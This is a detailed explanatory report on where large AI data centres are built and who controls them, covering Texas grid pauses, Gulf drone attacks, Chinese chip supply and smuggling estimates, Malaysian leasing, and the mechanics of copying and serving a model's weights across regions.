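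Amazon wants to take half the power from an existing nuclear plant in Texas. The state commission has until 12 December 2026 to decide, according to *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* (Energy News Beat). ERCOT and the commission's staff support the request if Amazon's supply can be cut within 30 minutes in an emergency. Such a deal saves the data centre time, but it takes electricity that other customers were using and that someone eventually has to replace.

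Flexible demand works because a grid has to be big enough for its worst hours, which leaves spare capacity during most others. A data centre that agrees to reduce its load in the worst hours may be able to connect before the utility has finished the upgrades. PJM's plan includes a "non-firm" service of this kind, and Senate Bill 6 requires large new users in Texas to accept being cut off in an emergency. Batteries can carry a site through a short interruption and smooth the sudden swings in power use that AI training produces. During a long interruption, the operator has to run generators or switch chips off.

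These methods shift the constraint to gas pipelines, turbine makers and air-quality regulators. They also favour countries with cheap domestic gas, such as the United States, the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas. Epoch AI found that when the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia but remained stable in the United States. It judged that finished data centres would keep running, but that a 10–20% increase in total costs could lead developers to cancel some planned projects in Europe and Asia.

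### Places that have limited new sites

Texas had attracted more large AI data centres than any other American state when its government slowed approvals in 2026. Governor Greg Abbott ordered a review in June. On 3 August he called for an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the ERCOT grid and paused the connections, which delayed "Batch Zero", the first group of projects that ERCOT was to study together (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits, including those for air pollution and stormwater on construction sites.

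In October two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that some construction permits were still going through despite the permit freeze. Texas's environmental agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency returned to normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

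That decision did not cover grid connections, which Abbott had paused until the audit was complete. ERCOT plans to present its findings on 10 December. Even if connections then resume, they may stop again after Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, takes office on 19 January 2027. She promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws.

The pause affected newcomers far more than sites that already had power. For example, Kern cites an Epoch AI estimate that the last two buildings at Abilene probably opened around 1 November, during the pause. A limit on new connections can therefore strengthen companies that are already connected.

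Some smaller countries acted years earlier, and usually replaced a blanket stop with conditions:

- **Ireland.** The regulator tightened its rules in November 2021, and the grid operator then effectively stopped new data centre connections around Dublin. A new policy in December 2025 reopened the door to large sites that bring generation or batteries equal to their full demand.
- **Singapore.** The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and ended the moratorium in 2022. It then chose four projects with about 80 megawatts between them, and in 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more. Together that is less than half of the IT power at Abilene.
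- **The Netherlands.** In February 2022 the government temporarily banned new data centres that have 70 megawatts or more and cover over ten hectares. A permanent rule followed in January 2024, with exceptions for designated areas in the north.

When one place turns developers away, they often build in another nearby. Johor Bahru, where the largest known AI data centre in Malaysia stands, is across the strait from Singapore. Limits on data centres have so far moved construction more than they have reduced it, and they exclude very large sites most reliably.

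### The Gulf as a test of political safety

The Gulf states seemed able to offer almost everything else developers wanted, including land, capital, gas and governments that could approve a project quickly. The United Arab Emirates also has the Barakah nuclear plant, whose four reactors have a capacity of over five gigawatts and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the planned Abu Dhabi campus, at full size, could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand, or roughly Barakah's whole output.

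The Gulf is less attractive on other measures. The researcher Amelia Michael, cited by Epoch AI, notes that the Emirates have higher energy costs than the United States, a difficult climate and a limited local workforce. Epoch AI suggests that companies plan sites there partly to stay close to Gulf investors, who have reportedly committed about $300 billion to AI. Even before counting the effects of the war, it doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres.

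The war began at the end of February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres and knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region. The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Epoch AI also mentions attacks on Oracle data centres in the region, but gives no details. It describes all the sites that Iran hit as non-AI data centres.

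The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. A cloud region normally has several zones so that customers can continue if one fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took down the whole region. By September Amazon had given up on restoring access to the Bahrain region and to one zone in the Emirates, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before the second failure. Amazon said it had exhausted every option for recovering the data of those who had not.

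Iran then threatened the AI sites directly. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guard declared 18 American companies in the Gulf "legitimate targets", according to Simanjuntak of the Asia Society. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi, near an air base that hosts American troops. The location had not previously been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters.

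Emirati officials have since been revising the design, according to six unnamed people cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four of them said the five-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, interceptors against drones and missiles, and some underground buildings, with the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first phase, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster, is to continue with modifications. G42, which leads the project, says work is progressing as planned.

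Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the attacks were meant to create hesitation about those plans but failed. The evidence so far mostly supports him on the Emirates. Construction has continued, and in November Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). But a company that finishes a site it has already started may still put the next one elsewhere. Dispersing data centres and protecting them with bunkers also adds to costs in the Gulf, which was not especially cheap to begin with.

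### Years to build and impossible to move

Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. This is very fast for projects of their size, although reaching full capacity takes longer. Colossus 2 had no computing power in February 2025, about 280,000 H100e that October and almost 1.5 million in November 2026. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana is slower. Epoch AI began tracking it in December 2024 and projected in mid-2026 that it would still have no computing power in December 2026.

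Chips can be moved by truck or aircraft, but the substation, cooling plant, transmission lines and right to draw a gigawatt stay with the site. A company that wanted to move its chips out of Texas would need another site with as much spare power, and would have to wait for a grid connection there. A developer planning a gigawatt site is therefore betting on the country's politics for many years, and the government knows that the site can't leave when it changes the rules.

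### When a site stops being visible

Building a gigawatt site is conspicuous because it involves new roads, thousands of workers and buildings that cover hundreds of acres. The cooling equipment and substation remain visible from above while the site runs, and much of the work also produces documents. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tracks about 5,000 data centres using property records, permits, power data, freedom-of-information requests and software that analyses satellite images (Data Center Richness, *Data Centers 2026*, 2026).

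Building a data centre underground only partly hides it. A site that uses a gigawatt of electricity gives off a gigawatt of heat, so it still needs power lines and a large cooling system with some connection to the surface. On-site turbines remove the need for a large grid connection, but they need fuel and give off hot exhaust.

Sites become gradually less visible as they get smaller. Epoch AI finds those below about 100 megawatts harder to detect. PJM's proposed registry of large loads would start at 50 megawatts, enough for about 43,000 H100e at Abilene's efficiency. Below 50 megawatts, a site starts to resemble an ordinary data centre. A Harvard-led study cited by The Vanguard USA estimated that 403 American hyperscale data centres used 82 terawatt-hours in a year, which works out at an average of 23 megawatts each. A building with that demand could run about 20,000 H100e and would look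 much like hundreds of others from above. Its electricity company would still know how much power it used, but not what it was computing.

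## Where does China run its AI, at home and abroad?

China's AI companies can get electricity and finished buildings quickly, but they can't get enough good chips. At home, they fill large sites with Huawei chips, which need far more power than Nvidia chips to do the same work. Abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, they rent Nvidia chips that American export rules do not allow them to own.

In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) of SemiAnalysis count over 1,000 data centres of all kinds in China, with more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. They worked building by building because published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's capacity and rents nearly all of that share. State-owned telecom companies own about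 a third of the total.

### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's internet users and companies are in the east, but much of its cheap electricity is in the north and west. Since 2022, a state programme called East Data, West Computing has steered data centres inland to use that electricity. Four of its eight official hubs are close to the main centres of demand: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four, in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, take on work from the rest of the country.

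Whether a computing job can move inland depends on how much delay it can tolerate. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Guizhou is about 1,500 kilometres from Shanghai, so a round trip takes at least 15 milliseconds. That is fast enough for training, chatbots or overnight backups, but too slow for share trading or controlling factory machines. Inner Mongolia's main data centre area, about 400 kilometres from Beijing, is close enough to handle almost any AI request from the capital.

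The programme's targets were for installed computing capacity. Such targets reward local officials for building, whether or not customers use the capacity. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives the goal for 2025 as 300 exaflops (300 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) in 32-bit arithmetic, which does not convert neatly into H100e. In 2023, a year into the programme, China already had 633 large data centres.

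Everlyn and colleagues report high vacancy rates in Chinese data centers and fierce price competition among developers. At Horinger, an inland cluster in Inner Mongolia, tenants reportedly fill about 76% of the racks. Everlyn and colleagues attribute the vacancies to developers having originally built for customers who wanted a few racks each, whereas AI companies want whole buildings. China can therefore have empty data center space and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time, because an empty rack has no chips and may lack the power supply and cooling that AI chips need.

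### Huawei's site at Horinger

The best-documented Chinese AI data centre is Huawei's site in the same cluster, near the city of Hohhot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that in November it had 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power, at a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Huawei owns the chips, which are probably a mix of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. Land clearing began in October 2023. The first AI building was running by June 2025, and two more followed in May and August 2026. Epoch AI dated these openings partly from coloured blurs in satellite images, which show that cooling fans are turning.

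Dividing each site's IT power by its computing capacity shows how much extra power the weaker chips need for the same amount of computing. The comparison sites are Colossus 2, the largest American site, and DayOne Nusajaya, the main site in Johor, Malaysia, which uses Nvidia chips.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2,100 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 845 |
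| DayOne Nusajaya | 473 | 584,000 | 810 |

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, its 170 megawatts could support about 200,000 H100e. Its capital cost is also higher, at about $79,000 per H100e compared with $31,000 at Nusajaya.

Epoch AI calculates Horinger's computing capacity partly from the efficiency of its chips, so the ratio depends on Epoch having identified the chips correctly. A comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's equipment supports the result. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system has 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 Blackwell GPUs. SemiAnalysis calculates that each Ascend has a third of a Blackwell's performance, but that the Huawei system has almost twice the total performance because it has five times as many chips. Tom's Hardware puts its power draw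 at nearly four times that of Nvidia's system, so it too uses over twice as much power for the same computing.

Newer chips may widen the gap. A building due to open at Horinger in early 2028 will have room for 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill 76% of that space, which would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 3,600 watts per H100e. The Ascend 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C because Huawei shrank its calculating parts. Smaller parts are less likely to contain a defect, which matters for a Chinese factory using older equipment. The version of the 950 expected at Horinger has faster memory, but H100e don't measure memory speed.

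On the latest figures, Horinger has about 5.5% as much computing capacity as Colossus 2. Epoch AI's figure of 7%, from early November, predates Colossus 2's latest expansion in Memphis. Another building should bring Horinger to 104,000 H100 equivalents around the end of 2026.

Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, may be larger, but estimates conflict. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data gave it 130,000 H100e. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 213,211 of Nvidia's H20 chips there, which at 0.15 H100e per chip is only 32,000 H100e. If the lower figure is right, neither of these Chinese sites had reached 100,000 H100e by November. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with slow arithmetic to satisfy American rules but fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models, so Zhangbei could still be an important site for that work.

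### DeepSeek's plan for Ulanqab

A far bigger site may follow at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans a data centre of about one gigawatt there, and that part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* adds that the company is preparing a large order of Ascend chips. All of this comes from unnamed sources. DeepSeek has not confirmed the site or the order, and nobody has published the number of chips or said whether a contract has been signed.

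Finding enough chips would be harder than finding the power. If the gigawatt refers to IT power, the site would hold about 480,000 H100e at Horinger's current efficiency. That is more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce for all its customers in 2026.

### Why chips are the limit

China builds power lines and data centres quickly. Everlyn and colleagues say that it is largely free of power constraints, labour shortages and public protests, and that developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. China's grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. Electricity costs only a small fraction of what a chip can earn in rent, so even an inefficient chip that uses two and a half times as much electricity for the same work would be worth running.

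Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of the estimate. At Horinger's rate of power use, Huawei's 2026 output would need less than two gigawatts of IT power, and China has about 20 gigawatts of data centres with scheduled opening dates.

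The tightest constraint on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. China makes little of it. According to Epoch AI, half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 depend on old stocks of Samsung memory and on memory smuggled in 2025, and only about 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

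Even chips that count as Chinese have often had foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found processor parts from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. McGuire says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of these processor parts for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Those supplies helped raise Huawei's recent output but are running out.

Imports therefore remain important. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. Both governments have since restricted the trade. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, and when it relented in July, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. McGuire thinks Beijing was negotiating for better chips, because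 Chinese companies badly needed the H20. Beijing may also have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei, since it urges companies to buy Chinese chips. In December 2025 Washington announced it would allow sales of the more powerful H200, but ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because it could not confirm them.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e divides China's supply by source:

| Source | H100e (median) | 90% range |
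|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China. A ChinaTalk reader's comment cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. The comment does not give the number format, but if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches about 0.99 petaflops, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. That is close to the total from the table, although the official figure may not cover the same chips.

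### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Smuggling appears to have brought China at least as much computing power as legal imports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the trade from both ends, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025.

On the supply side, Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, mostly from American indictments and press investigations, and got about 282,000 H100e. It lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25%. This gave an estimate of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

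At the buyers' end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reselling these chips is legal in China and dealers need to attract customers, so journalists have been able to find and interview them. For 2024, Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers, it estimated 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It then combined this with the supply-end estimate, which it weighted more heavily, to get 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

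Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged total: the indictment of employees of Supermicro, an American server maker (141,000 H100e), and press reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies wrongdoing (111,000). The estimate would change considerably if a court found either figure badly wrong. ChinaTalk's lower median of 452,000 isn't fully independent support, because both estimates draw on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

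The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures for their server trade is a more independent check on the total. The Supermicro case involved $2.5 billion of servers, amounting to 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, the trade gap would represent about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone, which is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, searched six months of government records and also concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

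A smuggled chip may be less useful than the same chip in Texas. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not repair a cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one.

### Computing abroad

Chinese companies have three main ways to compute abroad. They can run their own cloud regions, lease space in another company's data centre, or rent chips that another company owns and operates. These arrangements are easy to confuse because a Chinese company's work can run in the same building under all three.

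Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all sell cloud services from their own cloud regions abroad. Alibaba's include Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan, Germany and Dubai. Tencent's network also covers Southeast Asia, Japan and Germany, while Huawei has expanded further into Latin America, Africa and Saudi Arabia. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that all three have public cloud zones for AI in Thailand. Such zones may have few advanced chips. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

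Leased space is a much larger category. Everlyn and colleagues expect the big Chinese internet companies to double their leases abroad between 2026 and 2029, to almost four gigawatts, which implies nearly two gigawatts now. If all the space leased now held chips as efficient as those at Nusajaya, it would provide around 2.5 million H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Much of the space is therefore probably empty or full of ordinary servers for video, shopping and games.

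These uses are hard to tell apart. In Thailand, for example, the government has approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) project for TikTok to add servers, according to Yicai Global. At Nusajaya's estimated cost per megawatt, that money would pay for about 650 megawatts of AI data centres. But the announced purpose is "digital infrastructure", which could mean mostly ordinary servers.

Renting chips gives Chinese companies access to the best hardware, but most of the evidence about this practice comes from unnamed sources. Citing such sources, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had been moving the training of their latest models to Singapore, Malaysia and other countries since the H20 restrictions of April 2025. According to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, a non-Chinese company buys the Nvidia chips and runs the data centre, and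 the Chinese company leases the computing power.

Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, reportedly has about $3 billion in rental deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays another Financial Times report, which it labels a rumour, that Tencent will have access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, they would provide roughly 15,000 H100e, nearly a fifth of Horinger's computing power.

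ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100e is based on reported clusters like these, with a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say. A million H100e would be more than a third of China's supply, but in a later estimate, from November 2026, ChinaTalk put the rented share at only about a fifth.

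Chinese companies can probably use these chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay between China and the data centres. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the reported Alibaba and ByteDance training runs suggest that it works. China's limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay. The American rule of November 2026 may be too, because it gives data centres 90 days to get a licence if they supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

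### Johor

Most of the known large-scale capacity in Southeast Asia is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. About 60% of Malaysia's data centres are there. ByteDance, Tencent, Microsoft and Oracle all have a presence in the state, according to *Malaysia's data center boom* (Nikkei Asia). Its largest technology park, Sedenak, covers 745 acres. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were operating in November 2026.

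Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the main site had 584,000 H100e on 473 megawatts in October, about seven times Horinger's computing power. Satellite images do not yet confirm all of this. In the spring, six of the ten buildings were running, with about 282,000 H100e, and the rest looked nearly complete. Epoch AI assumed the remaining buildings would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity. DayOne, a Singaporean company, owns the site, but Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

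A site of this size strains local electricity and water supplies. An AI data centre that uses 500 megawatts continuously consumes more electricity in a year than the roughly 250,000 households of Johor Bahru, the state's largest city, according to Fortune (2025). Cooling takes more power in the equatorial climate, and Malaysia's water commission has warned of widespread shortages within five years even without the extra demand from data centres.

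It is unclear how much of Johor's capacity serves Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* cites several unnamed industry and government sources who estimate ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in the state. But a source familiar with DayOne told the newspaper that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of DayOne's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings and used the space for ordinary processors.

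These claims are hard to reconcile. DayOne had 29% of Malaysia's built capacity at the end of 2024, according to the business news site BeBeez. If it has a similar share in Johor and leases 40% of its space to TikTok, ByteDance could lease at most about 83% of the state's capacity, even if it took all the space in every other data centre there.

One explanation may be that the customers are not always the users. The source close to DayOne said four of its five largest customers were non-Asian companies, including Oracle. But BeBeez reports that DayOne worked with Oracle to serve ByteDance, and ChinaTalk treats a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor as the biggest uncertainty in its estimate of rented chips. DayOne's accounts could therefore list an American tenant even where a Chinese company uses the chips. Similarly, the New York Times reported that a Megaspeed subsidiary operated Nvidia chips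 for Alibaba in a Johor building owned by YTL, a Malaysian company. YTL says it provides only space, power, cooling and connections, and calls reports that it helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

Some of the planned capacity may never open. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*, in The Business Times, reports that Malaysia has secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of data centres. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators may have reserved large amounts of power before they had customers, half of it for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might not materialise. American cloud companies could take over some of this capacity, since those that meet certain conditions are exempt from the new licence requirement for importing chips.

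### What Malaysia plans to find out

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export or re-export powerful American AI chips or to send them through the country. A few months earlier, Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's trade minister at the time told the Financial Times, as cited by Fortune (2025). Because the permits cover chips that leave Malaysia, the government cannot use them to learn who uses a chip that stays in Johor.

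On 12 November 2026 the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. Operators will have to pay for electricity they reserve but do not use. Johari later narrowed the plan to GPUs subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. That would leave out Huawei's chips. The Digital Ministry expects to present its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

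These disclosures may not reveal the users. Johari's ministry said in November that it did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers but was collecting them. An analyst at the Malaysian bank MBSB told The Straits Times that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that a company that rents out only space and power may not know who uses the chips. Electricity data can expose a site that has imported thousands of GPUs but uses almost no power. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* cites Tom's Hardware's point that such data can't give an exact count of the chips.

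The minister's statements show how little the government knows. On 12 November he said some companies had rented space, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Six days later he said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in breach of American rules and needed the shipping documents before it could act, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

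### Who could stop a Chinese model in Johor?

Suppose ByteDance runs a model in Johor on chips that Oracle owns, in a building that DayOne owns. Beijing has authority over ByteDance, which has its headquarters and many of its staff in China. It could order the company to delete the model, hand over its data or stop renting abroad. It has already overruled companies' choice of chips by restricting H20 imports, even though they are short of chips. But Chinese police can't enter the building, and Beijing has no authority over Oracle's operations in Malaysia, so it couldn't make Oracle keep the chips running for ByteDance if Oracle ended the contract.

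Malaysia could cut off the electricity, inspect the site or seize the chips. So far it has chosen to follow Washington's lead. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in November, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise all data centre operators not to serve them, The Business Times reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Johari has told operators not to do business in Malaysia unless they comply with American rules. That policy protects the country's supply of chips and its largest source of foreign investment, but it also lets the United States restrict a Chinese company's computing in Johor without sending an official there.

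At Horinger, by contrast, China has authority over the land, the owner of the chips and the company that designs them. Washington can slow the delivery of new chips there, but it can't switch off the ones already running. Moving work from Inner Mongolia to Johor gives ByteDance better chips but also makes the work vulnerable to two more governments. Malaysia can act against a whole building without knowing who is using it, but to stop one company's model and leave the other tenants running, it would first have to find out which chips that company was renting.

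## How easily can a running model be moved to another data centre?

Moving a model to another data centre mostly means copying it. The operator sends the weights to the new site, loads them onto chips there, tests the new replica and directs users' requests to it. The old replica can keep answering until the new one is ready, so users may notice nothing. This is routine work for a model's lawful operator, but it requires six things at the destination:

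- the model's weights
- serving software, which loads the weights, schedules users' requests and runs the calculations
- suitable chips with enough memory
- a network route for users
- credentials, such as accounts and encryption keys
- someone who pays.

The first three depend on the model, but an operator that already rents from one cloud provider in several countries will usually have the last three in place.

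### Copying one trillion weights

A trillion-weight model stored in a 1 TB file is 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Real transfers are slower, because other traffic shares the link and the disks at both ends can limit the speed. Even at one gigabit per second, the file would arrive in a little over two hours.

Running the model takes much more equipment than sending it. A typical AI server has eight GPUs. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, so one replica needs two servers. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, closely matches this example. The *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* from vLLM, a popular serving program, lists 16 H800s as the smallest setup for the 8-bit version with long inputs. Each H800 has 80 GB of memory, the same as an H100.

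The two servers have 1,280 GB of memory in total, but vLLM uses only 90% of it by default, which leaves about 150 GB after loading the weights. That space holds the KV cache, the intermediate results that the chips store for each conversation in progress so that they don't have to reprocess all the text so far for every new word.

Newer chips have more memory. A single server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB and could hold the trillion weights, but vLLM's default setting would leave only about 15 GB for conversations. Storing each weight in fewer bits helps more. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a supercomputing centre in Bulgaria, puts the 4-bit version of a later Kimi model at about 594 GB, which fits easily on one H200 server. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, but its file is only about 1.56 TB according to AMD, which has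 run it on a single server with eight of its MI355X GPUs.

| Model | Size of weights | Copy at 10 Gb/s | Copy at 100 Gb/s | Documented setup for one replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | 594 GB | 8 minutes | 48 seconds | 8 H200s |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 16 H800s |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 125 seconds | 8 MI355Xs |

AMD wanted a simple setup that worked rather than the fastest one. For the same model, Nvidia publishes setups with 16, 32 or 48 GPUs, depending on the type of GPU. In the setups for its Blackwell chips, some GPUs only process prompts while others generate the answers.

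Once the weights are inside a data centre, loading them takes seconds. *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026) lists test results for Moonshot's loading tool. Loading Kimi K2 onto one group of 16 Nvidia H20s took 14 seconds, and loading it onto 16 such groups at once took 16 seconds. A new replica can also copy the weights from the memory of a server that is already answering users, which took about 17 seconds. These times assume the serving software is already running.

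### Finding free chips

Copying a model is quick, but suitable chips that nobody else is using are scarce. "Compute is a constraint across the entire industry", Anthropic said in a statement that Fortune (2026) published in April. Microsoft lists a lack of capacity in the chosen region among the common problems customers have when reserving computing power for a model, and advises them to try another region or let Microsoft choose one.

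Many companies can afford a single replica. An H100 can rent for $15,000 a year, so 16 of them cost about $240,000 a year, or $660 a day. A popular service needs far more chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these would draw about 23 megawatts and could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current demand, which he estimates at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day.

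To move that whole service, DeepSeek would have to find 16,000 free chips of the same kind, or roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The file it has to send is the same size however many replicas it runs. An operator could therefore set up an emergency replica abroad within an hour if it had chips waiting there, but moving a service with millions of users could take months of negotiating for capacity.

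### Moving requests instead of models

Cloud providers avoid much of this problem by loading the same model in many regions in advance, so they can send each request to a region with free chips. Requests are far smaller than the weights. In a two-hour sample that DeepSeek published, the average request had about 98,000 tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). At about four bytes per token, that is about 400 kilobytes, which takes less than a thousandth of a second to send at 10 gigabits per second.

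Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, does this in Bedrock, its service for renting models from Anthropic and other developers. Customers can choose between geographic routing, which keeps requests within an area such as the United States or the EU, and global routing. According to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, a global request can go to supported commercial regions worldwide and costs about 10% less.

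Suppose a company in Frankfurt uses global routing. It sends its request to AWS's Frankfurt region, where AWS checks the company's permissions and selects a region to do the work. The request then travels encrypted over AWS's own network to the selected region, where chips compute the answer, and the text comes back through Frankfurt. AWS charges the Frankfurt price and keeps the logs there. According to AWS, the logs show where each request ran, so the company can't choose the country beforehand but can find out afterwards which one it was.

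AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* says that stored data stays in the customer's original region by default, but prompts and answers may leave it. If AWS keeps prompts and answers to detect abuse, it stores them in the region where it processed them.

The list of possible destinations for a geographic option never changes after AWS creates it, but the global list grows as AWS adds regions. A request may go to a region that the customer has never enabled, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. Blocking regions by name does not prevent this, because AWS labels the destination of a global request "unspecified" when it checks permission. The customer has to block that label as well.

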